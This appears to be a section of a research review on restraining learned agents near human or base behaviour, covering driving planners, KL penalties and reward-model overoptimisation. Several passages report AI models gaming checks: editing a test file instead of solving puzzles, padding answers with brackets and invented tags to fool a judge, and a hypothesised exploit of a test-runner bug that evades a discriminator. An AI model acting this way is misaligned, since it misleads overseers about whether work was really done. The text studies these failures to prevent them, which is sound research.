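An imitator predicts where a driver would go, but a passenger also wants to choose the destination. Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine (2018), in *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control*, trained a network on 25 hours of driving in a simulated town. It receives a laser scan of the surroundings, the car's recent positions and the state of the traffic light, and it can score any proposed path for the next four seconds by how likely an expert would be to drive it. A route planner then supplies a goal, such as a point further along the road, and the system searches for the path $s$ that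 maximises

$$\ln q(s\,|\,\text{scene}) + \ln p(\text{goal}\,|\,s)$$

The first term favours paths an expert would probably take, and the second favours paths that end near the goal. The search starts from a random path and adjusts it step by step to raise the sum of the two terms. A simple controller turns the final path into steering, throttle and braking, and the system plans again after a short stretch of driving.

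The designer controls how far a goal can pull the car away from expert behaviour. In one version, the second term is a bell curve with variance $\varepsilon$, so a path that ends at a distance $d$ from the goal loses $d^2/2\varepsilon$ nats. Suppose a faulty route planner puts the goal in the oncoming lane, 3.5 metres to the side. With $\varepsilon = 1$ square metre, a path that stays in the correct lane loses 6.1 nats, and the car crosses over unless the driving model penalises the wrong lane by more than that. With $\varepsilon = 4$ square metres, the same path loses only 1.5 nats, so a smaller penalty is enough to keep the car in its lane.

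Rhinehart and colleagues tested a car with every goal placed on the wrong side of the road. It completed all ten trips in the training town, with 0.34% of the time in the wrong lane, and seven of ten in a new town, with 3.16%. This is direct evidence that a model of expert driving can limit the effect of a wrong goal. But the researchers knew the goals were wrong and raised $\varepsilon$ to compensate, which designers can't do for an error they haven't noticed. When half the goals were decoys, the car completed seven trips in the training town and five in the new one.

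The researchers also added a cost for hitting potholes, which didn't appear in the training data. In the new town, the car hit 35 of 154 potholes with this cost and 82 without it, but it completed seven trips instead of ten. It avoided potholes partly by driving closer to the centre line and sometimes entering the opposite lane.

### Several models in an unfamiliar street

The restraint depends on the model's scores being right. In a street unlike any in the training data, a network may give a high score to a dangerous path, and a search for high scores will tend to find it. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, therefore trained several networks and judged each path by the lowest score that any of them gave it:

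$$\max_s\, \min_k\, \big[\ln q_k(s\,|\,\text{scene}) + \ln p(\text{goal}\,|\,s)\big]$$

Suppose three networks that have never seen a roundabout give these invented scores to three paths:

| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the island | −1 | −9 | −8 | −9 | −6 |
| Into oncoming traffic | −8 | −1 | −9 | −9 | −6 |
| Around the island | −3 | −4 | −3 | −4 | −3.3 |

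A planner that uses only network 1 drives across the island, while one that uses the lowest score or the average goes around it. The method resembles Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator, except that it always returns a path instead of requesting help, even if every path has a terrible score.

Filos and colleagues trained their planners in one simulated town and tested them on kinds of road that the town didn't have. The demonstrator was the simulator's autopilot, so the tests are about staying close to a demonstrator in general, rather than to a human in particular. The table shows the share of trips the car completed without an accident or traffic violation.

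| How the planner scores a path | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Highest score of several | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Average score | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Lowest score | 87% | 88% | 42% |

The second row shows on a small scale how a search exploits errors in a model. This planner judges each path by the highest score any network gives it, so one network's mistake can be enough to make a bad path look good. At roundabouts, it did even worse than a planner with a single network.

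Using the lowest score doubled the success rate at roundabouts, but the car still failed on 58% of those trips. Networks trained on the same town can share a mistake, which was Hubinger's objection to using a group of networks as the cautious imitator. Filos and colleagues acknowledge that accounting for uncertainty in the plan isn't always enough. They tested whether disagreement between the networks could warn of a crash, using 50 scenes that ended in a crash for each method. Disagreement was a useful warning four seconds before the crash, but a single network's own score was not. In another version, the car signals the expert to take over when disagreement passes a threshold, then learns from what the expert does. Its success rate rose as it collected more of these demonstrations. On a real road, this would require someone ready to take control within seconds.

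### Close to the recording and off the road

Filos and colleagues' planner also did well on recordings of real traffic. In Boston, its predicted path was on average 3.29 metres from the one the human drove, compared with 3.64 metres for a single network. This was an open-loop test, in which the car never acts on the predictions, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the planner would drive.

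*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared open-loop and closed-loop tests on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. The open-loop score measures how closely a planner's eight-second forecast matches the human driver's recorded path. In the closed-loop test, the planner drives for 15 seconds and is scored on progress, comfort and obeying the speed limit, with heavy penalties for causing a collision or leaving the road. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

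| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned forecaster | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Simple driving rule | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| Extended driving rule | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| Recorded human path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The learned forecaster's only inputs are the centre of its lane and its own recent motion. It has no information about other road users, yet it had the best open-loop score of any planner in the comparison. When it drove, its errors compounded, and in one example it left the road. The simple rule, published in 2000, follows the centre of the lane and keeps a safe gap to the car ahead. In the same example, it took a different lane from the human. This was good driving, but it ruined the rule's open-loop score.

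Dauner and colleagues then showed that a planner can raise its open-loop score without driving any differently. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan. When they added a learned correction to the later part of the extended rule's plans, the open-loop score rose from 42 to 84, while the car made exactly the same manoeuvres. When they applied the correction to the whole plan, the open-loop score reached 87 and the closed-loop score in reacting traffic fell from 92 to 58.

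Even the human driver's own path scores only 80 when the surrounding cars follow a driving rule instead of repeating their recorded movements, probably because the gaps the driver used are no longer in the same places. Whether a path is safe depends on what everyone else does, so copying it closely guarantees little once the traffic changes.

The planners in this comparison are now old, but the mismatch between the tests still matters. Newer experiments let the agent drive. They count its collisions, often separating those it causes from the rest, and score its likeness to humans separately. The surrounding traffic is still a weak point. Dauner and colleagues warn that replayed cars ignore the agent, so they seem far too aggressive, while cars that follow a simple rule are unrealistically passive.

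### Self-play with 30 minutes of human driving

Self-play gives an agent much more practice than recordings can, but it can lead to driving that people wouldn't recognise. In June 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much human data an agent needs to correct this. Their method has two stages:

1. Behavioural cloning fits a network to recordings from Waymo's cars while expert human drivers were at the wheel. For the 30-minute version, the recordings are 200 scenes of nine seconds each. The researchers then freeze this clone.
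2. A new network learns from scratch by self-play. It receives 1 for reaching its destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise.

During the second stage, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + 0.075\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{clone}\,\|\,\text{agent})\big]$$

where the first term is the usual reinforcement learning loss and the average is over the situations the agent gets into. This is a forward KL penalty, whereas the Diplomacy agents used reverse KL. Training runs for 20 billion simulated steps, equal to about 63 years of driving, and takes 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

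The main test puts the agent into 10,000 new scenes in which every other road user repeats its recorded movements. A collision counts as the agent's fault if the other vehicle was in front of the agent and the agent was moving towards it. The last row gives the results for an imitation model trained on the full Waymo dataset, which amounts to 52 days of driving.

| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Reached destination safely |
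|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| 52 days, imitation only | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Thirty minutes of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, to less than half the imitation model's rate. The paper's opening figure gives 0.6% for this agent and its main table gives 0.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. The imitation model's low figure in the last column mostly reflects failures to reach the recorded destination, since it crashed or left the road in at most 5.5% of scenes.

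With 30 minutes of human data, the agent left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%. This largely offset the improvement, so the overall success rate hardly changed. With only 10 minutes, total collisions rose from 2.7% to 3.9% and the success rate fell.

Collisions that weren't the agent's fault also became more common with human data. They happened in 0.6% of scenes without it, 2.5% with 10 minutes of it and 1.3% with 30 minutes. The replayed cars may be partly responsible, because they can't brake for a car that wasn't there in the recording and sometimes hit the agent from behind. Agents trained with human data also drive more slowly, taking 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene compared with 3.8 seconds for agents trained without it, so there is more time for a replayed car to hit them.

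Some crashes also became less severe. Cornelisse and colleagues estimate how much each at-fault crash changed the car's speed, which is a good predictor of injury. The largest change fell from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second, and the share of crashes with a change above 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The published average changes, 2.1 and 1.8 metres per second, are hard to reconcile with these figures. The shares listed for the agent without human data imply an average of at least 2.5 metres per second, so the figures may not all describe the same set of crashes.

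### What the human data contributed

The penalty restrains the agent only loosely. The 30-minute clone completes 37% of scenes safely when driving by itself, while the agent penalised for departing from it completes 97%. Most of the agent's competence therefore came from the reward and practice. The clone seems to have influenced its style, since agents trained with human data kept larger gaps, cut in less and gave way at junctions. Cornelisse and colleagues say they don't yet understand how training corrects the clone's mistakes or how sensitive the result is to the clone's quality.

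The figure of 30 minutes counts only the recorded driving that the clone learned from. Self-play also used human data, because its road maps, starting positions and destinations came from as many as 50,000 recorded scenes. With the same clone and only 10 of these scenes, the at-fault collision rate was 14%.

An agent can have a low collision rate against recordings partly because it is familiar with recorded traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues also trained agents directly among replayed cars, without self-play. These agents caused collisions in only 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes in the replay test, but in 0.8% to 1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves. The imitation model also collided often when copies of it controlled all the cars, in 6.1% of cases compared with 0.2% for the agent with 30 minutes of human data.

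Agents with human data lost nearly all their advantage over imitation in difficult traffic. In the 200 scenes where the car's path crossed the most other paths, the best of these agents caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of runs, compared with 2.7% for the imitation model and 4.9% for the agent without human data. Human data helped less against cars that follow a driving rule and can react, lowering the at-fault collision rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. None of these tests included a person who could respond to the agent, and Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well the results carry over to real roads.

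All the rates are also very high compared with real driving. One at-fault collision in every 143 nine-second scenes is about one every 20 minutes. The experiment shows that keeping a system close to human driving can improve the behaviour a crude reward produces, but it gives no information about disasters that happen once in a million trips.

### A larger human model and the other direction of KL

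An earlier experiment used a much stronger human model. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) trained small driving networks by self-play and kept them close to an imitation model trained on all 500,000 Waymo training scenes. The imitation model receives the whole scene as input, while each agent receives only what is within 50 metres. The model therefore guides the agents at every step, including in situations that no recording contains. The agents are about 50 times smaller than the imitation model and simulate traffic about ten times faster.

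Chang and colleagues used reverse KL and also tried a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the human model gives to the agent's action. The two are closely related, because

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,h) = \sum_a \pi(a)\ln h(a) - \sum_a \pi(a)\ln \pi(a)$$

The first sum is the average of that reward. The second part, the entropy, is larger when the agent varies its behaviour. If training uses only the reward, the best policy for a single decision is always to take the most likely action, as the planner did in the mirror example.

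The experimental results fit this explanation. The table shows the Waymo realism score and the distance in metres between the recorded path and the closest simulated one.

| Training signal | Realism | Closest path |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.70 | 14.4 |
| Goal reward and log-probability reward | 0.69 | 21.1 |
| Goal reward and KL penalty | 0.73 | 4.1 |
| KL penalty, with penalties for crashing or leaving the road | 0.74 | 4.7 |

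Rewarding probable actions made the agents' behaviour less varied and no more realistic. The KL penalty made it much more realistic, and the agents no longer needed a reward for reaching a destination. The human model's quality mattered less than one might expect. Agents trained with a human model that scored only 0.64 for realism still scored 0.73. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that the human model acts as a loose guide rather than a target to copy.

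Their agents crashed and left the road less often than the imitation models used for comparison, which agrees with the results of Cornelisse and colleagues. The two experiments don't show which direction of KL is safer, because they also differ in the human model, the available actions and the amount of practice, which was 1 billion steps in this one. In the main experiments, pedestrians and cyclists also moved as recorded during training, so the agents may have learned something from them directly.

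Chang and colleagues propose using their agents as simulated traffic for testing driving software. They scored dozens of planners in replayed traffic, in traffic controlled by their agents, and in traffic controlled by the imitation model. The scores from their agents' traffic agreed less with the replay scores than those from the imitation model's traffic did. They take the lower agreement as a sign that their agents react more realistically. But unrealistic traffic could also lower the agreement, so this result alone doesn't show that the new scores are better.

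### A human habit that led to a recall

On public roads, driving like a person can mean breaking the law. Many drivers slow down at a stop sign but don't stop. In January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars in the United States because its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Beta), could do the same, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA.

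The "rolling stop" function in Tesla's FSD Beta applied at all-way stops, junctions where every approach has a stop sign. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* explains that it worked only under certain conditions. One was that the car detected no moving cars near the junction, according to International Business Times. The Brake Report quotes a top speed of 5.6 miles per hour from the recall report. Tesla told owners in a letter, *Important Safety Recall*, that it had decided the function was a safety-related defect, and it removed the function with a software update.

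Tesla's rolling stops are weak evidence about imitation learning, because the company designed its software to make them under set conditions rather than simply letting it learn them from recordings. But a system trained on ordinary drivers could easily learn the habit, and a penalty for departing from human behaviour would then help to preserve it. The reward in Cornelisse and colleagues' experiment wouldn't correct it, since a car that rolls through an empty junction hits nothing, stays on the road and reaches its destination sooner.

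## Experiments with a flawed goal

Researchers need to know the right reward to measure the harm that a wrong one does. The designers of real systems don't have the right reward, so researchers define both for their experiments. They train an agent on the wrong reward, called a proxy, and score it on the right one, which it never receives. They also vary how closely the agent has to stay to its starting policy.

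### Two reward models and a growing divergence

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the pattern for such experiments on language models. They started with a policy that was a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human demonstrations. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of human judges and marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels, then optimised the policy against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

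The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best of } n} = d\,(c_1 - c_2\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(c_1 - c_2 \ln d)$$

The first formula is for best-of-$n$ sampling, in which an agent draws $n$ answers from the starting policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score. The second is for reinforcement learning. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. According to these formulas, best-of-$n$ sampling loses its whole gain when the divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times.

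Best-of-$n$ sampling is closely related to a quantilizer, because it makes no answer more than $n$ times as likely as before. Even with $n = 60{,}000$, the KL divergence is only about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning used far more KL to get the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare how hard different methods optimise.

Most of Gao and colleagues' experiments had no KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not improve the gold score. The penalty only made training settle earlier on the same gold-score curve, much like stopping it early. This helps if training would otherwise have gone past the peak gold score, but designers without a gold model can't tell where that peak is. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

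Larger proxy models and more labelled pairs gave higher gold scores. A larger policy started from a better score but peaked at almost the same divergence. Since independent bell-curve errors wouldn't have made the gold score fall, Gao and colleagues think it fell mainly because the proxy became unreliable on answers unlike those it had learned from. They also point out that a well-aimed change can greatly alter behaviour within a small KL budget, as the heavy-tail theorem and the silent-teacher experiment later illustrated.

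The gold model is a learned stand-in for people. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this weakness by using a task with an exact true reward, in which language models explain the decisions of programs that enforce written policies. Running the program shows whether an explanation is right. Training on one checker that was too lenient lowered the true reward in every repeat of the experiment, and a second lenient checker lowered it more. The models were small (4 billion parameters), and the experiments used a single training method.

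### Whether developers still use the penalty

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all the leading language models had been trained with a KL penalty. Practice now depends on where the reward comes from. If it comes from a learned model of human preferences, training typically still penalises departures from the fine-tuned starting model, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

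Many developers have dropped the KL penalty when training on tasks where a program checks the answers, such as mathematics and coding. GRPO, a common algorithm for this kind of training, samples several answers to each question and rewards each one relative to the others. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) explains that GRPO usually includes a KL penalty and that a later variant, DAPO, removes it. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) kept the penalty when training directly from models that had only learned to predict text. But *MiMo* (2025) reports that Xiaomi removed it when training its reasoning model, and the training objective in *Olmo 3* (2025) doesn't include it. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) states that recent large open systems "have converged on omitting this term".

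Developers give several reasons for removing the penalty. The MiMo report claims that doing so lets the model reach its full potential without making training unstable. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omits the penalty because the model and the reference copy it requires didn't fit in the memory of two graphics processors. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) says the penalty slows training and may not improve the result, but notes that the Kimi team kept it for stability.

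The penalty harms performance much more in some tasks than in others. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested several penalty weights on a small model. In one task, the strongest penalty preserved the variety of the model's answers, and at least one of eight attempts was correct 82.5% of the time. In another task, that rate was only 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for a method that repeats correct solutions found earlier in training.

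Some KL penalties don't hold an agent near human behaviour. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), training collapsed without a KL term when the reward came only at the end of a task. But that term measured the distance from the policy that produced the latest batch of data, so the reference moved with the agent. The clipping rules that most training recipes retain also limit only the change from a recent policy. If each update made a one-in-a-million behaviour 20% more likely, it would be nearly certain after 76 updates.

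*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that when the penalty weight is zero, the objective no longer refers to the base model. The guarantees about KL budgets then don't apply. The model still starts as a text predictor, but how close it stays to that predictor depends on how training happens to go. However, these recipes are all open, and they don't show what the developers of the most capable closed models do.

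### Correct and human at the same time

Damani and colleagues put likeness to demonstrations into the reward itself. An answer earns

$$R = C \times D$$

where $C$ is 1 if the answer passes the checker and 0 if it fails, and $D$ is the discriminator's probability that the answer came from the demonstrations. The discriminator keeps learning throughout training. Because the two parts multiply, an answer that fails the checker earns nothing however human it looks.

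The experiments cover three tasks. In the first, a model repairs faulty Python programs, with 22,000 human repairs as demonstrations. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the checker alone made the model more accurate, but it learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. Adding the discriminator raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as ordinary training did, and kept the edits close in size to human ones. A version trained on the discriminator alone made small edits but was no more accurate. The demonstrations show the size of an edit more clearly than what makes a repair correct.

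The second task is to write stories. A story passes if a language model rates it above one a person wrote from the same prompt. Damani and colleagues used a different, stronger model as the judge for the final test. The share of stories that passed rose from 2% to 22%. Ordinary training did slightly better, but about 30% of its stories were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods.

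The third task has a deliberately flawed checker. The model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. It returns one file with its solution and another with the test that checks the solution. It is supposed to leave the test alone, but it can pass by editing the test. The researchers also run every solution against the original test, and the hacking rate is the difference between the pass rates on the returned and original tests.

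With ordinary training, the model soon stopped doing the arithmetic and edited the test instead. With the discriminator, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as with training on the original test. The hacking rate was 1%. Damani and colleagues also tried ordinary training with KL weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, and the hacking rate stayed above 96% for all three.

The demonstrations for this task came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and 10% of them contained the hack. The result therefore concerns closeness to a mostly honest AI demonstrator, not to a human.

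### Why the penalty was so cheap to ignore

The hacked demonstrations help explain why the penalty failed. Suppose the starting model copies them and edits the test in 10% of its answers, while it solves 20% of the puzzles honestly. A policy that always edits the test, but otherwise writes as before, is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats from the starting model, or less than 0.006 nats per token over a 400-token answer. With a weight of 0.01, the whole penalty is 0.023, while passing the checker earns a reward of 1.

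A policy that always solved the puzzle honestly would also receive a penalty of about 0.016, only 0.007 points less than the penalty for hacking. To solve every puzzle honestly, the model would have to get much better at arithmetic, whereas editing the test takes one trick that works on every puzzle.

The discriminator treats the same two policies very differently. Suppose it compares only answers that pass the checker, and that all the demonstrations pass. If the model always hacks, a hacked answer is ten times as likely to come from the model as from the demonstrations, so an optimal discriminator gives it a probability of 0.09 of being a demonstration. An honest answer gets a probability of 1. During training, the hacking rate rose at around step 30, then quickly fell to almost zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that the discriminator learned to recognise the hack once it had become common.

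The researchers also tried adding the two parts of the reward instead of multiplying them. A hack that the discriminator had recognised then still earned the full point for passing the checker, and performance on this task was much worse. In the bug-fixing task, adding them made little difference.

An optimal discriminator wouldn't have pushed the hacking rate down to 1%. At that point, about 1.6% of the model's passing answers are hacks, compared with 10% of the demonstrations. An optimal discriminator would then give a hack a 0.86 probability of being a demonstration and an honest solution 0.48, so the reward would favour hacking until the model hacked as often as the demonstrator. The real discriminator may have kept giving hacks the low scores it gave them at step 30. This error was fortunate, but designers can't rely on a discriminator's errors to be helpful.

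A more capable model could evade a discriminator better than these models did. The discriminator received only the two finished files, without the model's reasoning. If a more capable model found a bug in the program that runs the tests, it could leave the test file untouched and submit an ordinary-looking but wrong solution. The discriminator would have little to detect, and the hack would receive as much reward as an honest solution.

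The discriminator started as a copy of the model it was judging, so the two were roughly equal in ability. Christiano thought his meeting-halfway game would need this. Nobody has shown what happens in this set-up if the model becomes more capable than the discriminator. The models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Damani and colleagues say their results don't mean the method will always prevent reward hacking.

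### Penalising where the agent ends up

A chatbot's episode can be a single answer, but when an agent acts over many steps, small changes in its behaviour can add up to a bad outcome. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. The agent gives only slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on actions barely reflects this drift, while a penalty on occupancy measures does reflect it.

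Laidlaw and colleagues call a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking happens when an agent optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy, and their theorem limits the size of this shortfall.

Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The proxy $P$ then splits into a part that follows the true reward $T$ and an error $E$ that is uncorrelated with it:

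$$P = rT + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,E$$

The error averages zero under the base policy. Under the agent's occupancy measure, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its average to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_{\text{agent}}(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1$$

and $\mu$ is each policy's occupancy measure. Averaging the first equation over the agent's behaviour and rearranging gives the theorem:

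$$\text{gain in } T \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{gain in } P - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the agent raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 1.5, the true reward has risen by at least 0.33 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the true reward may have fallen by 0.25.

This measure is the order-2 Rényi divergence in another form. If the agent spends 1% of its time doing something the base policy does a millionth of the time, the KL divergence can be as low as 0.08 nats, but $\chi^2$ is at least 100. The theorem also requires that the agent never do anything the base policy never does.

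To apply the theorem, Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator to estimate the ratio between the two occupancy measures, and subtract a penalty based on it from the proxy reward. They tested this in four simulations:

- Self-driving cars among human drivers, with average speed as the proxy. Without a penalty, the cars blocked a motorway slip road so that traffic on the main road could move freely.
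- A pandemic, where the agent sets the level of lockdown and the proxy leaves out political costs.
- The insulin pump.
- A robot that waters tomatoes, which earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered.

They also trained a chatbot on a small reward model and checked it with a larger one. The table gives each method's true reward at the penalty weight that worked best for it. Higher scores are better, and those for traffic and insulin are in thousands.

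| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Tomatoes | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| $\chi^2$ penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| $\chi^2$ penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |
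| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

Every penalty prevented the worst results. Penalising occupancy did best in all four simulations. It recovered 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward made possible in the insulin simulation, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation. For the chatbot, occupancy and action penalties are the same, because each episode is one answer. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ once developers train language models over long conversations or with tools.

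The details of the penalty matter too. In traffic, a $\chi^2$ penalty on situations but not actions reached only −2.18, hardly better than the base policy. More importantly, the researchers used the true reward to pick the best penalty weight. The theorem suggests a weight, but it depends on the correlation with a true reward that designers can't measure. They would have to estimate the correlation, perhaps by having people score a sample of the base policy's behaviour.

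### When no weight is right

A penalty strong enough to stop a hack may also stop the agent from doing its job well. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) looked for cases of this in four small grid games. For each game they trained three policies: a safe but limited one, one that hacks the proxy reward, and one trained on the true reward. They scored each policy by its proxy reward minus $\lambda$ times its occupancy divergence from the safe policy, and checked whether any penalty weight $\lambda$ would rank the policy trained on the true reward above the other two.

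An invented example shows how this can fail. Suppose the safe policy earns a proxy reward of 10 at a divergence of 0, the intended policy earns 14 at a divergence of 2, and the hacking policy earns 30 at a divergence of 4. The intended policy beats the safe one only if the weight $\lambda$ is below 2, and it beats the hacking one only if $\lambda$ is above 8, so no weight makes it the best of the three.

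The table shows the percentage of ten runs in which at least one weight worked. Opryshko and colleagues made the policies random either by having them choose better actions with higher probability or by having them take the best action except for an occasional random one.

| Game | Graded, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | Graded, KL | Mostly best, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | Mostly best, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a box past a faulty button | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
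| Taking a forbidden short cut when unsupervised | 100% | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| Watering tomatoes | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Collecting diamonds, with a switch that makes rocks pay more | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This test is harder than the one Laidlaw and colleagues set, which required only an improvement on the base policy. Opryshko and colleagues compared three finished policies and did not train an agent with the penalty. Such an agent might have found a fourth policy that avoided the hack and did better than the safe one, as the tomato-watering robot did in Laidlaw's version of that game. The two studies are therefore compatible. A penalty can allow some improvement without allowing the best behaviour, and the gap is largest when good behaviour looks very different from the base policy.

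Opryshko and colleagues propose a rival method of their own. Before their agent learns from a new experience, it predicts how it would behave with and without that experience. It discards the experience if learning from it would make its behaviour worse, judged by its current estimate of the reward. The agent performed about as well as one trained on the true reward in all seven test tasks, including three with simulated robots. However, the method needs some initial data free of reward hacking, and it can't correct a reward that was wrong from the start. In their example, the boat-racing game, an agent that has learned to value boosts would not count circling to collect them as worse behaviour.

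### Steering away from sharp peaks

Ackermann and colleagues also try to prevent hacking without tying the agent to its starting policy. They argue that hacks tend to sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change to the model would lose most of the score. Real improvements should be less fragile. Their method, gradient regularisation, maximises

$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla J(\phi)\rVert^2$$

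where $J$ is the average proxy reward, $\phi$ stands for the model's parameters and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient $\nabla J$ lists how much the reward would change with a small change in each parameter, so a large gradient means that the reward is changing steeply.

Researchers trained small models on school mathematics problems, with either an exact checker or another language model as the judge. The language model judge received the correct answer but could still be fooled. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

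| Training | Exact checker, 0.5B | Exact checker, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No restraint | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The column headings give the models' sizes in billions of parameters. With an exact checker, the KL penalty made the smaller model worse and hardly affected the larger one, which fits the developers' decision to drop it. With the judge, training without the penalty cut the larger model's score from 37.5% to 1.9%. Models trained this way learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The KL penalty prevented most of the damage.

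This seems to contradict Damani and colleagues, whose KL penalties did nothing to stop hacking. The most likely explanation is that their starting model had learned from demonstrations that contained the hack, so hacking increased the KL divergence very little. A model that has hardly ever filled its answers with stray brackets has to move much further from its original behaviour to start doing so. This explanation agrees with the theorems, which imply that a KL penalty protects against things the base policy almost never does, but it remains a guess because the two experiments also used different tasks and penalty weights.

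In another experiment, Ackermann and colleagues kept the KL penalty but regularly reset its reference point to the current model, which left the model free to move further and further from its human-trained starting point. If training reached the optimum each time, ten resets would have the same effect as dividing the penalty weight by ten, because each round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{R/\beta}$ again. In practice, though, the resets worked better than any fixed weight they tried. According to a separate gold reward model that wasn't used in training, one model's summaries beat the reference summaries in 78.1% of comparisons with resets and 62.2% without.

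Gradient regularisation uses no model of human behaviour, so it gives no guarantee about actions that people would never take. Its theory assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, which is hard to justify for text. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves a more general limit. Suppose a checker accepts two kinds of answer, one correct and one wrong. Swapping which kind is correct would change neither what the checker accepts nor any record from training. A method that relies only on those records and makes one kind of answer rarer would therefore reduce hacking in one case and correct answers in the other. To guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers, designers need extra information, such as human checks of some accepted answers.

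Without that information, gradient regularisation depends on hacks being sharper than honest solutions. Ackermann and colleagues found no exceptions in their experiments, but they warn that the method could favour a reward that is wrong across a broad, flat region. For example, if a delivery robot's reward omits flower beds, every path across a wide bed saves about the same time, so the method would not steer the robot around the bed.
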